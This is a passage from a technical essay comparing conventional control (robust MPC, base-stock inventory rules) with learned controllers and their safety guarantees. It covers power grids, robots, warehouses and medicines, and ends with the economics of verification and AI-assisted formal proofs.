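| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

The new plan runs the generator at 3 MW and then 4 MW, and costs £1,300. In the worst case, demand over the three hours is 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5 MWh. In that case, the generator produces 4.5 MW in the second hour, and the battery is empty just as the third hour ends.

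The protection costs £100, or 8%, but most of that is a one-off because, on average, the extra 1 MWh is still in the battery at the end and the town can start the next three hours with it.

Robust MPC's lasting disadvantage is that it leaves less of the battery's capacity usable. If the forecast for the third hour were 2 MWh, ordinary MPC would still plan to switch the generator off, but robust MPC could not guarantee that this would be possible. The battery would have to hold between 2.5 and 3 MWh when the third hour began, and the second hour's error alone spans 1 MWh, twice the width of that range. The town pays another £300 whenever the generator has to run for a third hour.

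Protecting against the worst case is often excessive when a system has many separate sources of error. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, protect a constraint against the case where at most Γ of its n uncertain numbers take their worst values. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most

e^(−Γ²/(2n))

For 100 houses that may each use up to 1 kW more or less than forecast, full protection requires 100 kW of reserve. Setting Γ = 30 reduces the reserve to 30 kW, with at most a 1.1% chance of a shortfall. In a packing test with 200 items of uncertain weight, full protection cut the value of the load by 5.5%. Accepting at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the weight limit reduced that loss to 1.54%.

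An operator can therefore use ordinary optimization to get a smaller safety margin with a stated probability of failure. That probability is reliable only if the houses' forecast errors are independent. But on an unexpectedly cold evening, all 100 houses may exceed their forecasts together.

### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network that maps states directly to actions makes no plan, so the argument about extending the old plan doesn't apply. Its proof instead needs a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. A barrier certificate is a function B with three properties:

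- B is zero or less in every state where the system may start.
- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B is zero or less, the controller's next action keeps it zero or less.

A barrier certificate proves that the system stays inside a region that contains no unsafe states. MPC's terminal set is similar, since a known control rule keeps the system inside it. But the terminal set can be small, because MPC only has to steer the system into it by the end of each plan, while a barrier certificate has to cover every state the system may visit under the network's control.

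With random disturbances, a proof can usually only limit the probability of failure. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It resembles the score that limited the town's chance of a blackout, but it also proves that the system reaches a target. The score V has to meet four conditions:

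1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
4. Until the system reaches the target or V exceeds λ, each step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount.

The chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/λ. A score that starts at 1 and tends to fall will rarely climb to λ, and it cannot fall forever without the system reaching the target.

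For example, a robot stands 1 m from its charger and 3 m from a staircase in the other direction. Each step takes it 1 m towards the charger with probability 80% and 1 m towards the stairs with probability 20%. Let V be 0.5 at the charger and double with each metre, so that it is 1 at the start and 8 at the stairs. After one step, the average score is

0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V

V therefore falls by 20% a step on average, which proves that the robot reaches the charger safely at least 87.5% of the time. The true figure is 98.8%, so the proven bound is loose.

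In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound. If each step multiplies V by at most γ on average, and the system needs at least N steps to reach danger, the chance of success is at least 1 − γᴺ/λ. The robot needs three steps to reach the stairs, so its bound rises to 1 − 0.8³/8, or 93.6%.

A person can check three positions by hand, but a real robot can be in infinitely many. A verifier can divide the space into small cells and test condition 4 at one point in each. The condition must hold at that point with enough slack to rule out a failure elsewhere in the cell. The verifier can calculate the required slack from limits on how fast the functions change. If a cell fails, the verifier can divide it further or add it to the training data for the controller and the certificate, which are both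 neural networks.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable's range is divided into 100 intervals, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion.

### A 33% guarantee in nine rooms

The 2023 experiment had only two variables, the coordinates of a simulated robot in a square of nine rooms. The robot had to cross from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. With a single network trained for the whole journey, the robot occasionally hit a wall, and the older method could not prove anything about that network.

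The new method split the journey into shorter trips between rooms and trained a network for each. It had up to four hours to find a proof for each trip. It found no proof for some trips, and for the rest, the proved lower bounds on the chance of success ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route joined three trips, and multiplying their bounds guaranteed at least a 33.0% chance of success for the whole journey.

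The proof guarantees only that the robot succeeds at least a third of the time. The real success rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs on this route touched a wall, but a factory operator would be relying on the proof and would not accept a guarantee that low.

Žikelić and colleagues compared their method only with the earlier learned one, but robust MPC would also have been a natural comparison. The robot's nearly linear motion and bounded noise suit robust MPC well, although the walls would require some yes-or-no choices about which way to go around them. If the gaps were wide enough to pass through after MPC tightened its limits to allow for the noise, it could guarantee success every time.

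Recent proofs about power systems are similarly limited in scale. Kamal and colleagues' 2026 stability proof covered only four variables. Giraud and colleagues proved bounds for a 793-bus grid in 2025, but each bound concerned a single calculation, so there was no need to track a controller's effects from one step to the next.

### Adding a guarantee to a network

One way to combine a fast network with the guarantees of conventional control is to train the network to imitate a robust MPC and treat its mistakes as additional forecast error. If the town's network never differs from MPC by more than 0.1 MW, the plan can allow for hourly errors of 0.6 MWh instead of 0.5. The final reserve rises from 1 MWh to at most 1.2 MWh, which costs another £20 of fuel. For a small network, a mixed-integer program like the one used for power flow could prove the 0.1 MW limit.

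Training a network to imitate MPC can save a lot of computation. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in an office floor and a lecture theatre in Singapore. MPC saved 58% of the cooling energy, and a network trained to imitate it saved 52% with a hundredth of the computation.

A predictive safety filter changes the network's proposed action only when no safe plan could follow it. The filter solves the robust MPC problem with a different objective, staying as close as possible to the network's proposal. If the network proposes 2 MW for the town's first hour, the filter raises this to 2.5 MW, the lowest setting that still leaves a safe plan. The guarantee comes entirely from the filter, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. But solving an optimization problem at every step gives up most of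 the network's speed.

The Simplex architecture avoids this with a monitor that lets a fast controller act while the system is safe and switches to a backup before it is too late to prevent a violation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate to derive a switching test that takes little computation. In simulations of a microgrid with several energy sources, the design kept a neural controller safe even when an attacker tampered with its inputs. The neural controller remained active until shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

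According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), once the backup takes over in the traditional design, it keeps control permanently. A town using that design would soon lose the savings that justified the network, because a single bad decision would leave it with the cautious backup. The paper's version retrains the network and can return control to it.

Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach, in which the system checks the backup's planned path during operation and can always return to the last path that passed. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that such a design is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16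 aircraft despite occasionally giving unsafe commands. The reasoning is much like recursive feasibility, since the system always has a safe plan before the controller tries anything new.

Research still relies on a verified safe controller to back up the learned one. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), the safe controller takes over when the learned one can't justify its actions. The safe controller can be much simpler because it doesn't need the same abilities.

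### Shields and the limits of blocking single actions

A shield is a filter that blocks actions that are too dangerous in systems with a finite number of states, such as a board game or a simplified warehouse. Software calculates the lowest achievable risk after each possible action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. When the parameter δ is 0.5, the shield blocks any action with more than twice the risk of the safest one.

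They tested it on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts chase the player. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning program won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won none with or without the shield, which had taken almost six hours to compute. The shield looked only ten steps ahead and had nothing like a terminal set, so it could not stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

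This kind of shield does not limit the overall risk. If the safest action always adds 0.1% to the chance of an accident, the shield allows actions that add 0.2%, and a few hundred such actions make an accident quite likely. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the specification with high probability.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Their example works like a coin toss that leads to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster, and the specification allows a 50% chance of disaster. A controller that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms meets the specification, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with a safe controller must therefore allow both bad doors. But then it also allows a controller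 that takes the bad door in both rooms and always ends in disaster.

A safe shield must therefore block some controllers that would have been safe. In tests, the most cautious of the new shields blocked the same actions as older shields that tolerate no avoidable risk. Other shields start from records of past decisions and gradually allow more actions while keeping the guarantee, but they can need very many records. Robust MPC makes a similar trade-off when it keeps part of the battery in reserve.

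### Energy systems with hard limits

Glenn Ceusters, of the engineering company ABB and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has led a series of experiments on controlling systems that combine electricity and heat. *Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning in multi-energy system case studies* (Ceusters, 2021) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with MPC that used a linear model. Scores combined energy costs with a penalty for failing to match heat demand, and were scaled so that MPC with perfect forecasts scored 100%.

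| Controller | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MPC, perfect forecasts | 100% | 100% |
| Linear MPC, realistic forecasts | 98% | 89% to 90% |
| Best RL controller | 101.5% | 94.6% |

RL could beat MPC that had perfect forecasts because the MPC's linear model only approximated the simulated equipment. A better model might have removed RL's advantage. RL needed about two simulated years of training to overtake MPC that had realistic forecasts, and it made many unsafe decisions during that training.

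The next two studies added hard limits on how far heat supply could differ from demand. In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of handling an action that would break the limits: moving to the nearest permitted action, following a simple rule instead, or trying again until an action passes. In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) combined the first two and let the model behind the limits improve with new data. Results here are given relative to unconstrained reinforcement learning (RL), which is set at 100%.

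| Method | Score, 2022 | Score, 2023 | Average heat error, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained RL | 100% | 100% | 8.1% |
| Nearest permitted action | 104.0% | 103.4% | 2.3% |
| Simple rule as a fallback | 102.9% | 102.8% | 3.9% |
| Try again | 98.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nearest action, fallback and improving limits | Not tested | 104.9% | 2.5% |

Most of the hard limits improved the score, so safety did not have to reduce performance. Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, which rewards a better match between heat supply and demand. A score of 104.9% does not mean that energy bills fell by 4.9%. The limits helped most before any training. In 2023, random actions scored 35.7% on their own and 92.2% when the new safety layer corrected them.

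These limits were "hard" only in the model used to check them. In 2022 they allowed heat supply to differ from demand by up to 15%, and before training, the method that chose the nearest permitted action slightly exceeded that margin.

Both studies left out MPC on the grounds that it can include hard limits directly, so they don't show whether RL with hard limits beats MPC with the same limits. Multiplying the 2021 and 2023 scores would not show this either, because the simulated systems and test periods differed.

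Ruddick and colleagues, including Ceusters, later ran MPC and RL on real equipment. They reproduced the electrical circuits of four houses, using real batteries and solar panels but simulated car charging, and collected 48 usable days of data.

| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408 Wh |
| Decision tree trained in simulation | €171.7 | 27 Wh |
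| MPC | €172.8 | 296 Wh |
| RL | €216.1 | 594 Wh |

All four controllers had the same safety layer, which checked their actions every five seconds. Reinforcement learning had only 12 days to learn in each house, so its high cost is mostly due to unfinished learning. The researchers estimate that two years of learning would cost each household about €334 in extra electricity, which could be less than paying an engineer to build a model predictive controller.

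Model predictive control did no better than simple rules that used as much of the house's own solar power as possible. With perfect forecasts, it would have cost about €138 to €140. Some of the loss came from programming mistakes, including one where missing data made the controller predict solar power at night.

### Where a learned proof could go further

Run-time speed is the clearest advantage of a learned controller with a certificate, because the hard computation happens before the controller is switched on. In the energy systems above, the controllers chose new settings every 15 minutes, which gives an MPC solver plenty of time. Speed matters more for aircraft or power electronics, which may need decisions within milliseconds. But the certificate takes hours to produce and may need redoing when the equipment changes, while an engineer can often update an MPC by changing a few numbers.

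Learned certificates also suit some kinds of randomness better. A common form of MPC for uncertain systems limits the risk at each step. If the risk is 0.1% an hour and the hours are independent, at least one failure in a year is almost certain. A supermartingale limits the risk over a whole task, however long it takes. This is very useful for a robot that has to reach a charger, but less so for a grid, which never finishes its task. Jansen and colleagues note that a system that runs forever often has a 100% chance of eventually breaking a safety rule. A proof about a grid would usually have to cover a fixed period, such as the hours until midnight in the town's blackout specification.

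Nonlinear systems are a third opportunity. Robust MPC must calculate how far errors can spread over the plan, which is fairly easy for a battery and much harder for an aircraft near a stall. The method of Žikelić and colleagues works with almost any model that changes smoothly enough, but the number of cells has so far limited it to small systems.

*Towards Network-Aware Operation of Integrated Energy Systems* (2026) notes that MPC can use a neural network as its model, so a system can include a neural network and still use MPC. Robust MPC needs a limit on the model's error, and a proof that the network's predictions are never wrong by more than a stated amount would provide one. Proofs about neural networks could therefore improve conventional control as well as replace it.

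Both kinds of guarantee assume that the model describes the real equipment well enough, which was not always true in the four houses. Some batteries stopped supplying power at low charge in ways that the researchers could not find described in any of the manufacturers' documents, so the safety layer's calculations included power that wasn't available. The safety layer also left out reactive power at first, and the main circuit breaker in one house tripped because the total load was too high for too long. The team then added reactive power to the limits.

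## Restocking warehouses

A learned controller's mistakes do much less harm in a warehouse than in a power grid. A shop that orders too many kettles sells them later, and one that orders too few loses some sales and orders more the next week. Even so, supply chains are among the fields where ARIA wants to use verified AI, partly because some carry medicines.

### Two rules for one product

A shop checks its stock of kettles every Monday and can get a delivery the same morning. Between 1 and 10 customers want a kettle each week, with every number equally likely. Each missed sale loses £3 of profit, and each kettle left at the end of the week costs £1 in storage and tied-up money.

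A *base-stock* rule sets a target and orders enough each week to reach it. The shop would sell an eighth kettle that week with a probability of 30%, which is worth £0.90 on average, and would pay £0.70 on average to store it. A ninth would bring in £0.60 and cost £0.80, so the best target is 8. In general, the target is the smallest stock that covers demand with a probability of at least

b / (b + h)

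where b is the loss from a missed sale and h the cost of a leftover unit. Here that is 75%. Missed sales and leftovers then cost £3.70 a week on average, compared with £4.50 for a target of 6.

If every delivery also costs £7, the shop should not pay for one just to add a kettle or two. Under an *(s, S)* rule, the shop waits until stock falls to *s* or below, then orders enough to bring it up to *S*. The best values here are *s* = 3 and *S* = 10, for an average cost of £8.63 a week, compared with £10.70 for topping up to 8 every Monday.

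Base-stock and (s, S) rules are both provably optimal under fairly strict conditions. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) traces the base-stock result to work by Arrow and Karlin in 1958. The result assumes one supplier, a constant delivery time, customers who wait when the shelf is empty, and costs proportional to quantities. The standard version also assumes that demand is independent from week to week. Herbert Scarf proved in 1959 that an (s, S) rule is optimal when each order carries a fixed charge.

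Most customers don't wait, though. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% were willing to delay a purchase. The base-stock proof therefore no longer holds once deliveries take time. Suppose one shop has 8 kettles on the shelf, and another has an empty shelf and 8 kettles arriving in three weeks. A base-stock rule orders the same amount for both because it looks only at the total of stock on hand and on order. But the second shop will lose sales for three weeks and still have all 8 kettles when they arrive, so it should order differently.

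Uncertain delivery times make the problem harder because a later order can arrive before an earlier one. Having many products adds less difficulty if each has its own supply, because the shop can run a separate rule for each. If the products compete for space or share a delivery charge, separate rules may no longer be optimal. Gijsbrechts and colleagues also report little hope of finding the form of the optimal rule for a central warehouse that supplies several shops.

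### How much learning adds

Gijsbrechts and colleagues trained a deep RL controller on six small lost-sales problems for which they could compute the true optimum. Its costs were 3.0% to 6.7% above the optimum, compared with 3.8% to 9.9% for a plain base-stock rule. But a capped base-stock rule, which also limits the size of each order, had costs 0.2% to 1.5% above the optimum. Engineers can set this rule's two numbers in seconds or minutes, while training the RL controller took about 24 hours of processor time for each of roughly 250 settings per problem.

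The controller did better when deliveries took longer, because it learned to alternate between ordering four and five units. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that mixed the two quantities at random, and it performed just as well. In two tests with one warehouse and ten shops, reinforcement learning cut costs by about 9% and 12% compared with a base-stock rule with fixed targets. That baseline is weaker than the capped rule used in the first tests.

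In a much larger experiment at Amazon, Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network by replaying two years of sales, prices and costs for 80,000 products. They assumed that Amazon's orders did not affect demand or prices, so they could test any ordering rule on the same history. For days when a product was out of stock, they estimated the missing demand from visits to its web page.

They then replayed another 19 weeks. On a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, the network scored 79 and a standard base-stock rule scored 65. A simple correction for delivery times raised the base-stock rule's score to 74, closing almost two-thirds of its gap with the network.

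In a live trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to the network or to Amazon's production system for 26 weeks. Products assigned to the network had 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no significant change in revenue. This is stronger evidence than most of the building trials provide, because the randomized groups went through the same season and economy. But the production system used the standard rule, so the trial doesn't show how much of the 12% reduction the simple correction would have achieved.

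JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, also ran a field experiment. A neural network that chose orders directly cut both holding and stock-out costs, again compared with the company's current practice.

The largest recent deployment is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sets a stock target for each product. The software then subtracts the stock on hand and on order from that target, so the base-stock rule is part of the learned controller. The software also scales each target by past and forecast demand. In a test on past data, removing both the base-stock rule and the scaling raised the share of days that ended out of stock by about 10 percentage points and kept goods in the warehouse six days longer.

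Alibaba first tried the controller in July 2024 on a tenth of its imported products. These products spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse, relative to the other imported products. But Alibaba had picked products with stock problems, and some of those would probably have improved anyway.

The estimated gains from the April 2025 rollout were more modest. Alibaba simulated what its earlier software would have done that month and found that the new controller cut storage time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones. Stock-outs did not noticeably change. The gain was smaller for imported products partly because the earlier software searched more thoroughly for good orders on them. By October 2025, the controller was restocking every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, which amounts to over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

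Alibaba estimates that it needs 350m RMB less stock, assuming a total of 5bn RMB, which saves 13.3m RMB a year in the cost of capital. That is only about 13 RMB a year per combination, but it excludes any savings on storage and unsold goods. In *AI in Inventory Management*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2026) still describe the practical results of deep RL in this field as mixed.

### What a bad order costs

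Neither Amazon nor Alibaba reports a formal safety proof for its controller. Alibaba's controller is already approved to run without one, so a proof would be worth producing only if it had some benefit other than gaining approval.

Preventing ordinary mistakes would save little money. Alibaba's figures imply a cost of capital of 3.8% a year. If the controller orders 1,000 unneeded items at 200 RMB each and they sell three months late on average, the delay costs about 1,900 RMB. The loss is larger if the goods spoil or go out of fashion, but a simple cap on the size of each order would limit that loss too.

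Retailers can also measure low error rates quickly. Alibaba reviews a million combinations about once a week, so it makes roughly 50 million decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is badly wrong, it will see about 5,000 bad orders in the first year. The small town in the earlier example would need 82 years of operation to establish a similarly low blackout rate.

The exception is a mistake that affects every product at once. If a fault raised Alibaba's stock by 20% for three months, the extra capital would cost about 9.5m RMB, most of what the controller saves in a year. A limit on total weekly spending could prevent this without a proof about the network. Alibaba would have to redo such a proof each time it retrained the network, about every six weeks.

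### Language models against a simple rule

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared language models with a capped base-stock rule on 1,320 cases, based partly on sales at the clothing retailer H&M. A score of 1 means serving all demand with no leftover stock. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Method | Steady demand | H&M sales, reliable deliveries | Deliveries late or lost | All cases |
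|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Language model alone | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Model decides, with the rule's advice | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Rule decides, with the model's forecast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The language model beat the rule overall only because of the cases with unreliable deliveries, in which a quarter of orders never arrived. The rule kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. Since every order that did arrive took at most three periods, a programmer could fix much of this problem by removing orders older than that from the count. The rule also gave old and new sales equal weight, so it was slow to adjust to changes in demand. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical methods for detecting such changes could improve it.

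The model balanced costs poorly. When shortages went from being as costly as leftovers to 19 times as costly, the share of periods with stock left over rose only from 74% to 76% under the model, compared with 47% to 60% under the rule.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the cases in a classroom. People who saw advice from both the rule and the model scored 0.53, while the model with the rule's advice but no human involved scored 0.48 on the same cases. Removing human supervision would have lost money in this experiment, though stronger models may narrow that gap.

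In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026), a language model questioned a simulated manager and passed the answers to conventional inventory algorithms. This cut costs by 32.1% compared with letting GPT-4o solve the whole problem. The baseline was another language model, so the result mostly shows the value of using the algorithms. The approach could help small firms that have no one to set up such algorithms.

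### What SAILS set out to prove

SAILS, the ARIA-funded logistics project that HASH leads with the University of Oxford, focuses on chemicals and medicines. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists safety stock sizing among the processes HASH planned to model, which would allow a direct comparison with base-stock rules. HASH's public report on the project, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, describes six possible uses for verified controllers, from managing suppliers to planning factory capacity.

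In one of the report's examples, a refrigerated vaccine shipment is getting too warm. The controller could reroute it, pause it in cold storage or send replacement stock. It must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment, and it must never choose an action that makes overheating more likely.

Ordinary warehouse software can enforce the first requirement by blocking the release of any batch without a quality sign-off, much as an interlock does in a chemical plant. The second is harder because it depends on predictions of weather, delays and how long the packaging stays cold. A proof could help there if the world model describes these factors well.

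HASH has published use cases, modelling tools and a plan for deployment, but no completed proof. The report cites estimates that Europe wastes €4bn of vaccines a year in refrigerated transport and that temperature problems cost the drug industry over $35bn worldwide. These are total losses, and the report doesn't estimate what share a verified controller could prevent, or what share better sensors and conventional planning could.

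The interviews in the report offer mixed support for the idea that proofs would enable automation. Many of the people HASH interviewed did not want full automation soon and preferred to approve or change an AI's decisions. However, planners often redo an AI's analysis by hand when they can't trace its reasoning, and a certificate might save some of that work.

Other obstacles have little to do with proofs. Company data is often incomplete, suppliers may refuse to share theirs, and experts haven't written down much of what matters. HASH's plan therefore starts with combining data and recording how people make decisions, and ends with automated action. The early steps would also improve conventional planning. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview, the company's chief executive still described real-world applications as the goal for the next year.

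### Medicines and a shock that hits everyone

For a medicine that keeps well, the base-stock formula already gives the amount to stock. If a hospital values a missed dose at £999 and storing a spare one costs £1, it should hold enough to cover demand 99.9% of the time. The formula works less well for blood platelets, which last only about a week, and not at all for a therapy made from one patient's own cells. Timing matters much more for these products and a mistake may be impossible to correct, so they are better candidates for a proof than kettles or common painkillers.

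The other serious case is a shock that empties many warehouses at once. In a post published by the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive argues that past data cannot contain every dangerous combination of events, such as a port closure during a surge in demand. This is a weakness of replaying history. Madeka and colleagues' data ended in August 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Testing 80,000 products doesn't help much, because the tests all cover the same two years.

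A proof can cover a combination of events that has never happened, but not a shock that the world model rules out or gives far too low a probability.

Suppose ten hospitals each normally use 10 boxes of a drug a week and start the week with 15. A central store holds another 20, and the hospitals can't share boxes in time. In the world model, each hospital independently has a 5% chance of needing 20 boxes in any week. The central store can top up four hospitals, so a shortage requires at least five to double their use in the same week. Under the model, the chance of that is about one in 16,000, and a proof could certify this figure.

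Suppose an epidemic doubles demand at every hospital for one week every ten years. The true weekly risk of a shortage is then about one in 520, which is 30 times the certified figure. The assumption of independence is false in this case, and no controller could prevent the shortage, because the hospitals need 200 boxes and only 170 exist.

Engineers can guard against some unforeseen causes of high demand by specifying a range of demand instead of a probability. If the specification requires enough stock to meet up to double the normal demand at every hospital, it covers any increase within that range, whether it comes from an epidemic, a contaminated rival drug or something else. The central store then needs 50 boxes, which a planner can work out without AI. If demand triples, the stock is no longer guaranteed to be enough, and someone has to decide which hospitals go short.

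## How strong the incentive to adopt is

A shop that orders too many kettles bears nearly all of the cost itself, but a grid company that causes a blackout mostly harms other people. An operator that pays for only part of the harm from an accident will spend less on protection than the total harm would justify. Laboratories and states also worry that a rival may gain from their caution.

### An operator's break-even point

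A verified controller is worth more to an operator than the best permitted alternative if

s × Δp × L + m + w > g + c

- Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident.
- L is the total loss from an accident, and s is the share of it that the operator bears.
- m and w are the yearly savings from smaller safety margins and less supervision.
- g is the yearly value of the performance given up.
- c is the yearly cost of modelling and proving.

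The value of g depends on what automation the rules permit. Where they bar unverified AI, the operator compares the verified controller with the conventional baseline, so g can be negative.

For Britain's grid, L has an official price. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) values each MWh that customers lose in an outage at £25,393. Suppose a transmission company, which owns the high-voltage lines in its area, is considering a verified controller for its switches and voltage equipment. A bad decision by the present controller could cause a four-hour blackout in a city that uses 1,000 MW. The city would lose 4,000 MWh, worth £102m.

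If verification cuts the yearly chance of a loss of about £100m from 2% to 1%, it saves an average of about £1m a year. If it costs £300,000 a year (£100,000 in lost performance, £120,000 for proving and £80,000 for modelling), the benefit is more than three times the cost, leaving aside margins and supervision.

Ofgem charges the company only 25% of the value of the lost electricity, and only for losses above a small yearly target. It also caps the yearly penalty at 0.38% of the company's regulated equity, which is roughly the shareholders' stake in the network. For a company with £3bn of regulated equity, the cap is £11.4m.

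| Who is counting | Loss from the blackout | Yearly value of the proof | Worth £300,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | £102m | £1,016,000 | Yes |
| Company paying 25%, no cap | £25m | £254,000 | No |
| Company paying 25%, with the cap | £11.4m | £114,000 | No |

The cap matters more as the accident gets bigger. If the whole country lost 30 GW for ten hours, it would cost £7.6bn. Cutting the yearly chance of that by one percentage point would be worth £76m a year, but the company would still gain only £114,000. Two of the three transmission companies asked for even lower caps, but Ofgem refused because it wanted a strong deterrent. The formula leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which might deter it more than the fine does.

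Removing the cap would not fully solve the problem, because a company with £3bn of equity cannot pay for a £7.6bn blackout. A regulator could instead require the proof or let customers pay for it. In the city example, customers would pay £300,000 a year for protection worth £1m.

The same rules pay far more for smaller margins. A transmission company can keep 10% of what it saves NESO in constraint costs. If a proof let the company carry more power safely and saved £20m a year, or 1% of Britain's thermal constraint bill, the company could earn £2m. That is almost 18 times what it gains from preventing the city's blackout. A company would therefore earn more by using a proof to carry more power on its lines than to make them safer. But Ofgem pays the same reward for line ratings that follow the weather, so the proof would have to produce savings that better measurement could not.

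Public bodies may value security more than the official price implies. Britain's reliability standard allows an average of three hours a year in which supply falls short. According to the Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which advises the government, NESO and ministers have chosen much more security than that. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) again asked the government to review the standard. Suppose a megawatt of spare capacity costs £75,000 a year. That is £25,000 per MWh if the capacity covers three hours of shortage a year, and £150,000 per MWh if it covers half an hour. An operator willing to pay the higher price would pay six times as much for a proof that prevented the same blackout.

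The official price is also a rough average. Researchers ask customers how much compensation they would want for a power cut and divide the answer by the electricity those customers would have used during it. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives a similar headline figure of £23,271 per MWh but warns that it can mislead. Customers mind winter power cuts more than summer ones, but the winter figure is lower because they use more electricity in winter. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) says that the value of lost load also omits some harms that only long outages cause. The £7.6bn estimate for a ten-hour national blackout is therefore probably too low.

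### Cheaper proofs

Some proofs have been easy to produce for years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes automatic solvers that run a billion times a day to check security controls on Amazon's cloud storage. This is possible because each question can be written in a simple logical language. General proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a mathematical argument, can express far more but were notoriously hard to use.

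AI has changed this quickly. In September 2025, researchers on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, discussed a new AI-assisted proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. People had written the plan for the proof, and they refined it whenever the AI agent struggled. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant to do the same job.

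Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a proof with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and stores each statement separately from its proof. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says people and AI agents can work on different parts in parallel. Engineers could divide a proof about a large control system in a similar way if they can state precisely how the system's parts interact.

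The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. Noqta's *Claude Fable 5 Developer Guide* (2026) lists a price for that model of $50 per million output tokens, so the output would cost about $300,000. The actual cost could be quite different, because Anthropic used an internal model and this estimate leaves out the text the agents read. Smaller proofs can cost far less. Agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to prove that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

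If AI cuts the cost of proving by 90% in the city example, the yearly cost of verification falls from £300,000 to £192,000, of which £180,000 is modelling and lost performance. A company that bore 25% of the loss without a cap would now pay for verification, since it gains £254,000. The company with the cap gains only £114,000, so it would not pay for verification even if the proof were free.

The 90% fall is an assumption, and Fermat's theorem is a favourable case because the agents could follow a published human proof. Nobody has written a proof for a new grid controller, and the property engineers want may be false. AI can also find new proofs, as Anthropic notes about recent work on the Riemann hypothesis. But many proofs about neural controllers require a computer to check an enormous number of cells, and writing Lean faster does not reduce that number. To reduce it, AI would have to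 find better certificates or divide the system into parts. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple hoped that AI would make verified software faster and cheaper to produce. That seems a safer prediction than the same claim about power grids.

### What a cheap proof leaves unchecked

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement as in Lean's main library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. Readers therefore have to take very little on trust.

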